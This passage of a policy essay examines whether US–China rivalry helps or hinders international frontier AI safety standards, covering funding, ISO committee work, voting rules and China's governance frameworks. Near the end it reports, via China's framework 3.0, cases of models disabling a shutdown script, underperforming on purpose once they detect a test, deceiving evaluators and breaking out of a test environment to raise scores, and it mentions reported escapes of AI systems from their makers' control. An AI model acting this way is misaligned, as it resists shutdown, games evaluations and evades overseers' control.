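More money would help only up to a point. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent funding for CAISI and mandatory evaluation of the most capable models before release, citing both severe risks and American leadership. The Institute for Security and Technology replied that there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control, or even cyber and biological capabilities. It also pointed out that OpenAI's plan would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would depend on the centre having enough staff and equipment to finish on time.

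### China's support for standards

No comparable total for Chinese state spending on AI standards appears to be public. The available national figures give the number of standards, not the amount spent on them, and do not show how much of the effort goes to severe risks.

Some Chinese experts have contributed to safety work. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and a Chinese government think tank, alongside the British Standards Institution and SaferAI. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends dangerous-capability tests before release, thresholds set in advance, and a way for people to take over or shut down a system.

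The report is a scholarly assessment and does not bind anyone. It ranks crime, false information and attacks on critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and says that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks remain poorly understood. It argues for more work because dangers cross borders, and does not cite beating the United States as a reason. Of the 24 countries it assessed, fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If rivalry has been drawing experts into frontier safety worldwide, most countries' institutions do not yet show the results.

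### Rivalry or alarming models

Much of the American work on severe risks came in 2026, when governments had reasons besides rivalry to worry about AI models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the cyber capabilities of advanced models. According to Budd's letter, the order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring those capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.

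In a week when Washington and Beijing were arguing over whose models other countries should use, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) judged that the most important news was what a model had done in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such incidents would have alarmed governments even if China had no AI industry.

The two causes are hard to separate, however. A model that can break into networks is more frightening if a rival might steal it or build its own. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in mid-June the US government allowed only citizens to access two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Treating a powerful model as a national security matter can also direct the money to work that standards committees cannot use. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides when to share the classified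 assessments with developers and researchers, and an international committee cannot adopt a test that its members may not read.

Comparing what followed different shocks would help separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of danger. DeepSeek's R1 raised concern mainly about competition in January 2025, because it showed that a Chinese company was closer to the American frontier than many people had thought. So far, it seems to have led to comparisons of Chinese and American models and a flat budget. The cyber abilities and runaway agents of 2026 raised concern mainly about danger, and several of the models involved were American. So far, they seem to have led to guidance on controlling agents. This suggests that danger led to the safety work, but the evidence is weak because the workshop that came out of the Action Plan took place between the two shocks.

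Comparing countries would give stronger evidence of whether danger or rivalry drives funding. Britain, Canada, Singapore and the United States all learned of the same incidents in 2026, but they differ greatly in how far they see themselves as competing with China. If danger drives funding, spending on frontier tests should rise in all four. If rivalry drives it, the American increase should be by far the largest and go mostly to areas where the United States is competing with China. Britain's institute already has a much larger budget than CAISI, which suggests that a government can fund this work without leading the race. Fear of China alone appears to have left CAISI's allocation at $10 million, so the first budget Congress passes after the 2026 incidents will be a useful test of whether danger raises it.

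## Whether market positioning displaces safety content

Even if rivalry with China brings little new money to safety work, it can change how standards experts spend their time. Few people understand both frontier models and committee procedure. If their employers see standards mainly as a way into foreign markets, these experts may spend the year on documents that help sell products and have no time left for a test of models' hacking ability, even if nobody opposes the test.

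Suspicion could also keep safety content out of standards. Suppose the British proposal for a cyberattack test reaches SC 42 soon after American officials have published poor results for Chinese models. A Chinese delegate might conclude that Britain wants to keep Chinese models out of foreign markets, and vote against the test whatever its technical merits. American delegates might treat a Chinese safety proposal the same way.

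If commercial work is using up experts' time, a committee's project list should include many commercial projects and few on severe risks. If suspicion is the problem, we would expect safety proposals from a rival country to fail, or to pass only after their strict requirements are removed.

### What SC 42 works on

In June 2026, ISO's public catalogue for SC 42 had 93 entries: 43 published, 49 under development and one withdrawn. The table below leaves out the withdrawn one and sorts the rest by title. Each item counts once, under the first of these descriptions that fits:

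- safety: preventing harm, keeping people in control of a system, or reporting incidents;
- testing: measuring or testing an AI system;
- data: the quality or handling of data, including "big data";
- management: how an organisation runs, governs or certifies AI work;
- quality: desirable features, from fairness and transparency to efficiency and event logging;
- terms: vocabulary and everything else, such as use cases, overviews and architectures.

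The one exception is general guidance on risk management and impact assessment, which counts as management because it describes a process for any AI system.

| Main subject | Published | Under development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Data | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Quality | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Testing | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Management | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 43 | 49 | 92 |

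Four of the eight safety items concern functional safety, which means keeping machines from injuring people when something fails. The other four cover the controllability of automated AI systems, human oversight, incident reports and the risks of generative AI. Only the generative AI item, a draft, clearly addresses severe risks from general-purpose models. Drafts on incident reports and on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, might also address them, but it is impossible to tell from their titles. None of the 43 published titles points to such risks.

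Someone else would sort a few items differently. The catalogue also omits other committees' work, such as the guidance on threats to AI systems that JTC 1's security subcommittee is writing. But no reasonable change to the sorting rule would raise the count from one clear case in 92 to a large number.

Such a low count could reflect commercial work crowding out safety, but it could also reflect unsettled science and slow procedures. The catalogue can't show what the experts would have written without the commercial work. Much of the list, such as the definition of "big data", has little obvious commercial value. Safety items make up 12 percent of the drafts, against 5 percent of the published documents, and testing's share has risen from 12 to 22 percent. If the contest over standards were increasingly pushing safety out, those shares should have fallen. The rise in safety items is modest,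 though, because three of the six safety drafts are parts of one series.

Chinese-led projects are not unusually commercial either. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) lists 11 SC 42 documents that Chinese experts had led or were leading. Classified by the same rule, five concern terms, two testing, two safety, one data and one quality. Safety makes up a larger share of these than of the other 81 projects, six of which concern safety, but the numbers are so small that a single project makes a big difference. The Chinese-led projects include the document on controllability, the published SC 42 item most closely related to loss of control.

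China's work outside SC 42 is more commercial. Of the 78 international AI standards that it says it has led, 49 are for particular sectors. CCTV News' *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), the state broadcaster's report on the announcement, mentions a project on AI models for running cities, with experts from 16 countries, and a published standard on predicting when factory machines will need maintenance. Nearly 400 Chinese experts have registered for AI work at ISO and IEC, but SC 42 accounts for only 155 registrations, so most of them work elsewhere. This may not take much away from frontier safety, because engineers who specialize in factory maintenance could not easily switch to writing tests for loss of control.

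The Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42 also added two commercial priorities in the second half of 2025. One is a scheme for grading the intelligence of consumer devices, with separate parts for televisions, glasses, speakers and earphones. The other is a model for assessing how well companies have adopted AI. SESEC interpreted the additions as a shift towards standards that help industry make money. Committee officials said China needed the grading scheme because buyers there had no good way to judge how intelligent a product was. Such work would take up experts' time even if China had no American competitors.

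### Surveillance standards at the ITU

The best-known case of companies using AI standards to win markets concerns surveillance. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies including ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, so a company that wrote one could gain an advantage in selling to their governments. Critics objected that the proposals went beyond technical specifications and recommended uses for the technology.

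Their objection about privacy and human rights was serious, but the case is weak evidence that market positioning displaces frontier safety content. The proposals dealt with a narrow technology years before general-purpose models became a concern, and there is no sign that they replaced a stricter safety text.

The facial recognition case probably did more to increase suspicion. More than five years later, the AI Action Plan still cited Chinese efforts on facial recognition standards as a reason to counter China's influence in international bodies. Some distrust is reasonable when a company that sells cameras writes the rules for using them. That distrust is less useful if delegates extend it to every Chinese proposal, including one about AI models helping people build weapons.

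### A new name for the American institute

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His main stated reason was opposition to regulation. In his announcement he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Rivalry appeared in the centre's new tasks, which included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

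Although its name no longer included the word "safety", the centre still covered much of the subject in its later tests and guidance. However, its focus on "demonstrable" risks could have made it slower to study dangers that nobody had yet seen.

Britain had made a similar change four months earlier, when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. By then, some politicians associated "AI safety" with policing speech. Dropping the word was partly a way to avoid that argument, which would have been a reason to change the name even without a race with China.

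### China's proposal on generative AI risks

The strongest evidence that market positioning does not simply displace safety content is a safety project that China proposed. In November 2026, Xinhua reported a generative AI risk guideline whose title matches that of ISO/IEC TS 25568, which SESEC lists among the Chinese-led projects in SC 42. The document is only a draft Technical Specification, though Chinese state media call it an international standard.

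The proposal came from China but soon became a shared project. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a form dated April 2024, lists SAC, China's national body, as the proposer and an Alibaba employee as the project leader. SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, which has an Irish convenor, circulated an outline in June. When ISO opened the ballot that October, the form listed SC 42 itself as the proposer, with a contact at ANSI, the committee's secretariat. The Alibaba employee was still the project leader.

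The ballot closed on 22 January 2025, and DIN, the German standards body, says the project started on 12 February, so the proposal must have won the necessary votes and promises to supply experts. ISS, the Serbian standards body, says the project reached its current stage, a committee draft, on 8 May 2026. Individual countries' votes are not public, so the United States may have opposed the proposal. But if delegates generally rejected safety proposals because they came from a rival, this one would probably have failed.

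According to ISO, the document covers the objectives to consider when identifying risks, the sources of risk over a system's life, the people and organisations at risk, and guidance on analysing and treating risks. The outline that ISO circulated with the proposal gives more specific objectives. One is "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge". Under this objective, an organisation should consider whether its system makes it easier to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or helps with hacking, malware and phishing. Another is to avoid "uncontrollable model autonomy", such as a model behaving differently under human supervision.

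The outline therefore mentions all three severe risks that a frontier safety standard would address. One reason the ballot form gives for the project is that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls specific to generative AI. For the developer in the earlier example, help with hacking would become a named risk that it should consider.

But the outline still fails the test of content. Its clauses on analysing risks contain only headings, and those on treatment and controls are blank, so it includes no capability threshold, required test or condition for stopping. Later drafts may have filled these gaps, but they are not public. Even if they have, the document would be guidance that a developer could follow selectively.

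Commercial interest may have shaped how the outline assigns responsibility for malicious use. It gives that responsibility to regulators and to companies that provide AI products and services, but not to the developers of the underlying models, on the grounds that malicious users are hard to manage at the level of the model. This is partly true, because a service provider can watch for suspicious accounts, but a developer can't monitor people who download its model. The arrangement also benefits Alibaba, which releases open-weight models that other people run, and it would equally benefit American developers of open-weight models. It is a weakness for frontier safety because no service provider can stop someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

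The outline also asks for generated content to "align with mainstream social values". CSET finds that China's own generative AI standards reflect its leaders' concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable, which may also explain this requirement. The requirement appears alongside the provisions on weapons and hacking and has not replaced them.

Market positioning plays a part in China's plans for a national version of the ISO document. Alibaba Cloud staff who contribute to the ISO document were also the main drafters of the Chinese standard, which was discussed in December 2025 with SESEC's observers listening. The drafters planned to borrow ISO's framework but expected to rewrite much of the technical detail for use in China. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national standard before ISO finished, partly for a "first-mover advantage". The wish to be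 first encouraged work on safety guidance here, although the two texts may end up quite different.

The claim that this is the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI depends on how one defines governance. Chinese and American companies collaborated in 2024 on two documents about testing the security of generative AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*. Researchers from Nvidia and other companies wrote one, and employees of Ant, an Alibaba affiliate, wrote the other. The World Digital Technology Academy, a non-profit, released both at a UN event in Geneva.

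Singapore has its own SC 42 project on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarks and red teaming. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that SC 42 considered the project at its April meeting, which more than 35 national bodies attended, including those of the United States and China. Safety proposals can evidently come from several countries, and delegates from rival ones still meet to discuss them.

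### The race as an argument against safety duties

Debates about legislation give clearer evidence of harm. They matter for standards because a standard that describes how to test models loses its most reliable users if a legislature drops the duty to test.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples of companies citing China to oppose such duties. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman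 also launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that would help China win.

Critics have also treated calls for safety as a sign of Chinese influence. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for more international cooperation on AI regulation. The American Edge Project's chief executive responded that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

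Rivalry can weaken supporters of safety in China too. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the AI Action Plan's opening words about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is a single remark, reported second-hand, but it describes how suspicion on one side could increase suspicion on the other.

The article draws on a paper that criticises the race narrative, and Transformer discloses that its main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks. Most of the article's examples are public statements that anyone can check. They show that opponents of safety duties used the race argument, but not that it changed the outcome.

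California's record is mixed on that point. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of considering where AI was used and how risky that use was. A year later he signed SB 53, while industry groups were still citing China to argue against state laws. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 because it lets companies set their own thresholds. The race argument may have contributed to that, but so may companies' other objections.

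### How much safety would cost

If safety duties cost little, the race gives little reason to reject them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of safety testing. Two non-profits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, and the article assumes that a large company might spend $25 million on similar tests. It estimates that training GPT-6 would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most about a thousandth to the cost of training.

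People at AI companies told the blog's author that staff, complexity and delay would bring the real cost closer to 1 percent. Outside audits and technology to verify the location of chips might add another 1 percent. The blog's author estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. Extra costs of 1 to 2 percent would reduce that effective advantage to about 9.8 times.

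These numbers are rough, but testing could cost several times more and still not decide the race. Some legal requirements could even help the United States. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them.

The estimate covers mainly disclosure, testing and audits. A capability threshold could set a developer back much more, because it may require the developer to wait. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, so a six-month halt in development would use up between a quarter and a half of it. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months, and the same halt would use up about three-quarters of that lead. A halt in public release would set the company back less, since it could keep using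 the model to build the next one. The race argument is therefore weak against a duty to run a hacking test but stronger against a duty to stop when the model does too well on it. Existing standards most lack duties of the second kind.

### Opposition that does not depend on China

Companies have cited competition with China to support many demands besides weaker safety rules. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. This was long before anyone proposed a threshold for frontier models. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in support of faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. When a company uses the same argument for everything it wants, the argument is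 weak evidence of why it wants any particular thing.

The debate over chip exports also raises doubts about motives. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed safety regulation in the name of the race but favoured selling more advanced American chips to China. According to an IFP calculation cited in the blog, one proposal for such sales would cut the American advantage in newly added computing power from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. Any safety law under discussion would reduce that advantage far less. Sacks argued that China would otherwise build its own chips and that the United States gains if Chinese AI depends on American ones. Even so, one would expect someone worried only about losing the race to examine chip sales at least as closely as safety tests.

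Rivalry with China is less central to standards work in Europe, where committees are writing standards to support the AI Act, which already contains safety duties. Yet Nannini and colleagues cite The Future Society, a non-profit, which concluded in a report that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They add that researchers' main catalogues of attacks on AI agents came out too late for the draft cybersecurity standard to reflect them. The comparison is imperfect because the European drafts were not meant for frontier models in particular, but it suggests that a committee can miss new dangers even when it has a legal mandate and little reason to treat its work as a race.

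## Whether rivalry slows agreement

Even if China and the United States both wanted a frontier safety standard, they might take years to agree on the text. Economists have studied this problem mostly in standards that make products work together, where everyone gains from a common choice but each company prefers its own design.

### Why committees stall

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe the choice as a game between two players. Each player gets a payoff of B if the two go separate ways and C if they adopt a common standard, plus a bonus of D if the common standard is its own. Suppose that the United States and China each have a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack. If B is 3, C is 6 and D is 2, the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first:

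| | China uses the American test | China uses the Chinese test |
|---|---|---|
| United States uses the American test | 8, 6 | 3, 3 |
| United States uses the Chinese test | 0, 0 | 6, 8 |

The zeros are for the unlikely case in which each country adopts the other's test. Both countries do better with either common test than with separate ones, and once they share a test, neither gains by being the only one to switch. But each would get 2 points more if the common test were its own rather than the other's.

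*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) models negotiation by a committee in this position as a war of attrition. Each side waits for the other to concede, though delay hurts both.

In a simple version, each side loses 0.1 points for every month without a standard. A side will keep waiting only if the chance that its opponent concedes that month, multiplied by the 2-point bonus, is at least 0.1. In equilibrium the two are equal, so each side concedes with a probability of about 5 percent a month. The expected length of the dispute is the bonus divided by twice the monthly loss, or 10 months. By then each side has lost 1 point to delay, which cancels out its average gain from holding out.

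Rivalry changes these numbers if each government also cares how the other does. If each side counts every point its rival gains as half a point lost, the United States would value the American test at 5 (8 minus half of 6) and the Chinese test at 2 (6 minus half of 8), so the bonus for winning would rise from 2 to 3. Delay also hurts the rival, so each side's net loss from it would fall to 0.05 points a month. The expected length of the dispute would rise from 10 months to 30.

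Giving in also becomes less attractive, because the losing side now gains only half a point over separate tests, down from 3 points. If the rivalry were a little stronger, each country would rather keep separate tests than accept the other's. The figures are invented, but rivalry would push in the same direction with other figures, because a country that cares about its relative position gains more by winning and loses less by waiting.

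How much the parties lose from delay may matter even more for safety standards. Developers can sell models without a safety standard, whereas nobody could sell 5G phones without an agreed code. Some developers may prefer to have no standard, and they would lose nothing by holding out. The lack of settled tests adds to the problem because, as Farrell and Simcoe note, people become more sceptical of self-interested claims about a design when its performance is hard to measure.

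### Ways out of a deadlock

In Farrell and Saloner's model, committees are slower than having each side commit to its own design and hope the other follows, but they are more likely to produce a common standard, and they do better overall even when the value of speed is counted. They do better still when participants can also act on their own during the talks, presumably because a firm commitment by one side gives the other a reason to stop waiting. If several large developers adopted a hacking test while SC 42 was still debating it, the debate might end sooner.

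SC 42 also has many members besides China and the United States. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) found that a neutral participant with the power to break deadlocks can improve on a war of attrition, even if it doesn't know which proposal is better. No single country has that power in SC 42, but members such as Canada, Japan and Singapore could together play a similar role by backing one of the two tests.

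A committee can also end a dispute by leaving the disputed part out of the standard. According to *Four Paths to Compatibility*, participants sometimes settle for a partial standard or add options that let each vendor do things its own way. For frontier safety, this could be worse than a delay, because a standard that let each developer choose its own threshold would be quick to agree on but would require too little of them.

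### What slowed internet standards

The theory has had one large test, on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's basic protocols. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) studied how the IETF's work slowed as the internet became commercial. About half of the IETF's participants came from the private sector in 1993, and more than 80 percent did by 2001.

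The study covered 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe measured the commercial stakes in each group by the share of organisations on its mailing list that had commercial internet addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

A simple comparison of slow and fast groups would be misleading, because companies may be drawn to subjects that are difficult anyway. Simcoe therefore compared standards with a second kind of IETF document, which provides information or describes an experiment but does not carry the organisation's endorsement. These documents go through the same review as standards, often in the same groups, but companies have little reason to fight over them. A slow chair or a hard subject should delay both kinds. If growing commercial participation delays only the standards, conflict is the more likely cause.

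In the main estimate, based on 1,166 published documents, each extra percentage point of commercial participation in the working groups added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the unendorsed documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies an extra delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months, while the average standard took 774 days. Other versions of the calculation gave 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, or roughly four to twelve months in all.

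Two of the more detailed results are discouraging for frontier AI. Delays grew most where technology was changing fastest, such as in new internet applications. The extra delay was also about five months longer for standards with academic or non-profit authors than for those from companies. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise because they could not trade patent licences or concessions on other standards. Much of the public knowledge about testing frontier models is in universities, non-profits and government institutes, which may have the same difficulty.

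However, the study measured commercial stakes, not nationality, and it concerned standards that let products work together. It supports the claim that committees slow down when members have more to gain from winning. National rivalry could raise those stakes in a similar way, but nobody has measured by how much.

Some delay can also be useful. In Simcoe's model, a committee that waits may get a better technology. An earlier version of the paper found that other IETF documents cited the slower standards more often. Longer debate may have improved those standards, or important standards may attract both more argument and more citations.

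### How many votes can block a standard

Suppose that 30 countries, all of them P-members, vote on the British hacking test at the enquiry stage in SC 42. To pass, the draft would need at least 20 votes in favour and no more than a quarter against, so eight negative votes would block it. Either China or the United States would need seven other countries to vote with it to block the test. One country could block a draft by itself only if three or fewer votes counted.

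Abstentions make it easier to block a draft. If ten of the 30 countries abstained, six negative votes would be enough. The rule that opponents must give technical comments makes blocking harder. If one of eight opponents gave none, its vote would not count, and the draft would pass with seven of 29 votes (24 percent) against it.

The number of negative votes needed also depends on the stage and the type of document. With the same 30 countries, it takes 11 negative votes to defeat a proposal for new work, so a minority of eight could not stop the project at the start but could reject the finished draft. If it did, the ISO/IEC Directives would let the committee's chair put the revised text forward as a Technical Specification, which can still contain requirements. A Technical Specification needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting, so it would again take 11 votes to stop it.

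If there is an urgent market need, a committee can publish a Publicly Available Specification, which is even quicker. It needs only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot, but it lasts at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. A majority that wanted a hacking test quickly could therefore publish one even if China, the United States or both objected.

Either country might find seven allies to oppose a text that many governments disliked, but then the opposition would extend well beyond the rivalry, and the text might have failed even without it.

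### How one delegation can cause delay

A determined delegation has more influence between votes, when it can delay the work. The working group has no formal vote to end an argument, and it must respond to every comment. If China or the United States sent several hundred detailed comments on the hacking test, the experts would have to work through them all, helpful or not. Sustained objections also take up the leaders' time, since the leaders must try in good faith to resolve them.

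A delegation with one ally can force the committee to hold a meeting. After the comments come in, the secretariat may propose to issue a revised draft or move on to the enquiry vote. If two P-members disagree within eight weeks, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting. If the meeting fails to reach agreement, the next draft can take 12 weeks to appear. Members then have at least eight weeks to comment, and the secretariat has up to four weeks to compile the replies. Another round can therefore take 24 weeks, plus the time needed to arrange the meeting. Two P-members can also force a meeting over the chair's decision after the enquiry vote.

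The rules limit these tactics. The committee's leaders can record an objection and carry on, and the ISO deadline of 36 months, or 48 with an extension, restricts how long anyone can delay a project. The deadline puts pressure on a delegation that wants a standard based on its own test, because it would get no standard if ISO cancelled the project. But a delegation that wants no standard at all only has to prolong the argument until time runs out. Because the discussions are private, outsiders cannot tell how often delegations have used these tactics or whether Chinese and American delegations use them against each other.

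### ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards

Public timelines of finished and unfinished standards allow a rough comparison of two committees. China and the United States both take part in SC 42, but neither has a national member in JTC 21, the European committee. European national bodies can, however, appoint people who work for foreign companies.

| Document | Start | Latest milestone | Time taken |
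|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | October 2020, approval of the project plan | December 2023, publication | 38 months |
| European quality management standard | May 2023, the Commission's request | January 2026, end of the public enquiry | 32 months to that point |
| Six other main European standards | May 2023, the Commission's request | Early 2026, still working drafts | About 32 months without reaching enquiry |

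ISO/IEC 42001 moved fairly steadily. The British deadline for public comments on its enquiry draft was 2 January 2023, according to the AI Standards Hub (2022), a British information service. That was about 27 months after SC 42 approved the project plan, around five months less than the European standard on quality management took to reach the same point. The final draft from ISO/IEC (2023) is dated 22 September 2023, and ISO/IEC published the standard on 18 December.

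Relations between China and the United States were poor throughout this period. In October 2022 the United States imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China, but SC 42 finished the standard 14 months later. The rivalry may have slowed the work, but a committee that included both countries still produced a standard in a little over three years.

The European standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by the end of April 2025, and the revised deadline is the end of this month. Nannini and colleagues list the six that were still working drafts in early 2026: one each on risk management, cybersecurity, data quality, and bias, and two on trustworthiness, covering subjects such as human oversight and accuracy.

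Officials have responded to the delay by shortening the procedure. Six drafts can skip the final vote. The Commission stressed the urgency and said it would assess the drafts before their public enquiry. Neither measure concerns China. The Commission also made its first request more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the committee started work while lawmakers could still change the requirements it was supposed to explain.

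JTC 21 has been slow even where the text already existed. According to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, it did not send ISO/IEC 42001 to a European enquiry until 20 November 2025, almost two years after international publication. The remaining steps took less than six months, with the Slovenian standards body publishing its edition on 7 May 2026 (SIST, 2026).

The comparison shows that a committee can be late without Chinese or American national members. It doesn't rule out that rivalry causes delay, because the European drafts are harder to write. They must turn legal duties into requirements that regulators and courts can use, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 leaves many of the difficult decisions to companies. If SC 42 tried to write a hacking threshold, it might take much longer than 38 months, even without a dispute between China and the United States.

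### Standards and the pace of frontier models

Both committees are slow compared with the technology. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached tasks of up to 27 hours. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

If this pace continued for the 36 months that ISO allows a project to reach approval, the length of tasks a model can handle would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold to nearly 14 years of full-time work for a person. The trend may well end sooner, and METR's tasks do not measure danger directly. But experts who begin a standard today cannot assume that the models on sale when it is published will resemble the ones they are writing about.

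By the same estimate, task length would grow about four and a half times during a delay of nearly eight months, like the one Simcoe found at the IETF. Default voting and comment periods at ISO and IEC take slightly longer, at 38 weeks, so even a committee whose members agreed on everything would lose at least as much time to ordinary procedure.

A delay would weaken some safety provisions more than others. A benchmark that is hard for current models may be useless within a year because every new model passes it. A threshold such as "the model enables a person with little training to break into a company network" describes a level of harm, so it stays relevant as models improve. A committee could agree on such thresholds first and leave the exact tests to a document it can revise more quickly.

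### How much delay rivalry can explain

When a standard reaches publication, rivalry has probably delayed it by months rather than years. The IETF results suggest that a large increase in the stakes can add four months to a year. ISO's deadline also limits how long a dispute can last. In Europe, where China has no vote, immature science, slow procedures and difficult legal requirements cause delays at least as long.

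This estimate leaves out problems that wouldn't show up as delays in ISO's catalogue. Governments may decide not to propose a frontier safety standard because they expect years of argument, or a committee may drop its strictest provisions to publish on time. Either could do more damage than a late standard.

Researchers could measure the delay better by repeating Simcoe's method on SC 42. The committee publishes Technical Reports, which contain no requirements, as well as International Standards, which usually do. If rivalry slows agreement, standards should have taken increasingly longer to finish than reports as relations between China and the United States worsened, especially on subjects where the two countries have competing proposals. The first results would be rough, because the procedures for the two types of document differ somewhat and SC 42 has published only 43 documents.

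## How far China's safety standards match Western ones

Chinese and American delegates would find it easier to agree on a frontier safety standard if their governments already asked similar things of their own developers. The best Chinese document to compare with Western standards is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024.

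### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024 with its own English translation, reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guides the project, and its computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the acknowledgements include leading laboratories and universities, along with Alibaba and Huawei. Some of the companies that would have to follow any resulting standards therefore helped to write the framework.

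No version of the framework is law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls 1.0 a governance "toolbox", and CAC's announcement of 2.0 describes it as a technical document of the committee. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng says that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee companies.

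Version 1.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorted risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology such as biased training data, and application risks, which come from how people use it. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second version added a third category, derivative risks, which covers wider effects of mass adoption such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. Geopolitechs counts three categories in version 1.0, perhaps because that version mentioned some of these wider effects without a separate heading. The effects it mentioned included an AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control, so the Chinese text has covered loss of control from the start.

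Version 2.0 also introduced five risk grades (low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious), based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Presumably, a recipe chatbot would rank near the bottom and an agent that runs a regional power grid near the top, because the agent acts on its own and many people depend on it.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names a state institute for cyberspace studies and a CAC technical centre among the drafters. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three categories, but it treats agents and robots as separate sources of risk and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. A box in the text gives examples from industry reports of models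 that disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, deliberately did worse once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

Someone who read only these passages could take them for the work of a Western AI safety institute.

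### From guidance to standards

Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, since both are guidance that could inform later rules, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260's work so far gives this some support. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks, and it published the draft ten months later.

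The grading standard was one of several documents that TC260 issued in 2026:

| Month | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January | General guide to the security of AI applications | Draft practice guide |
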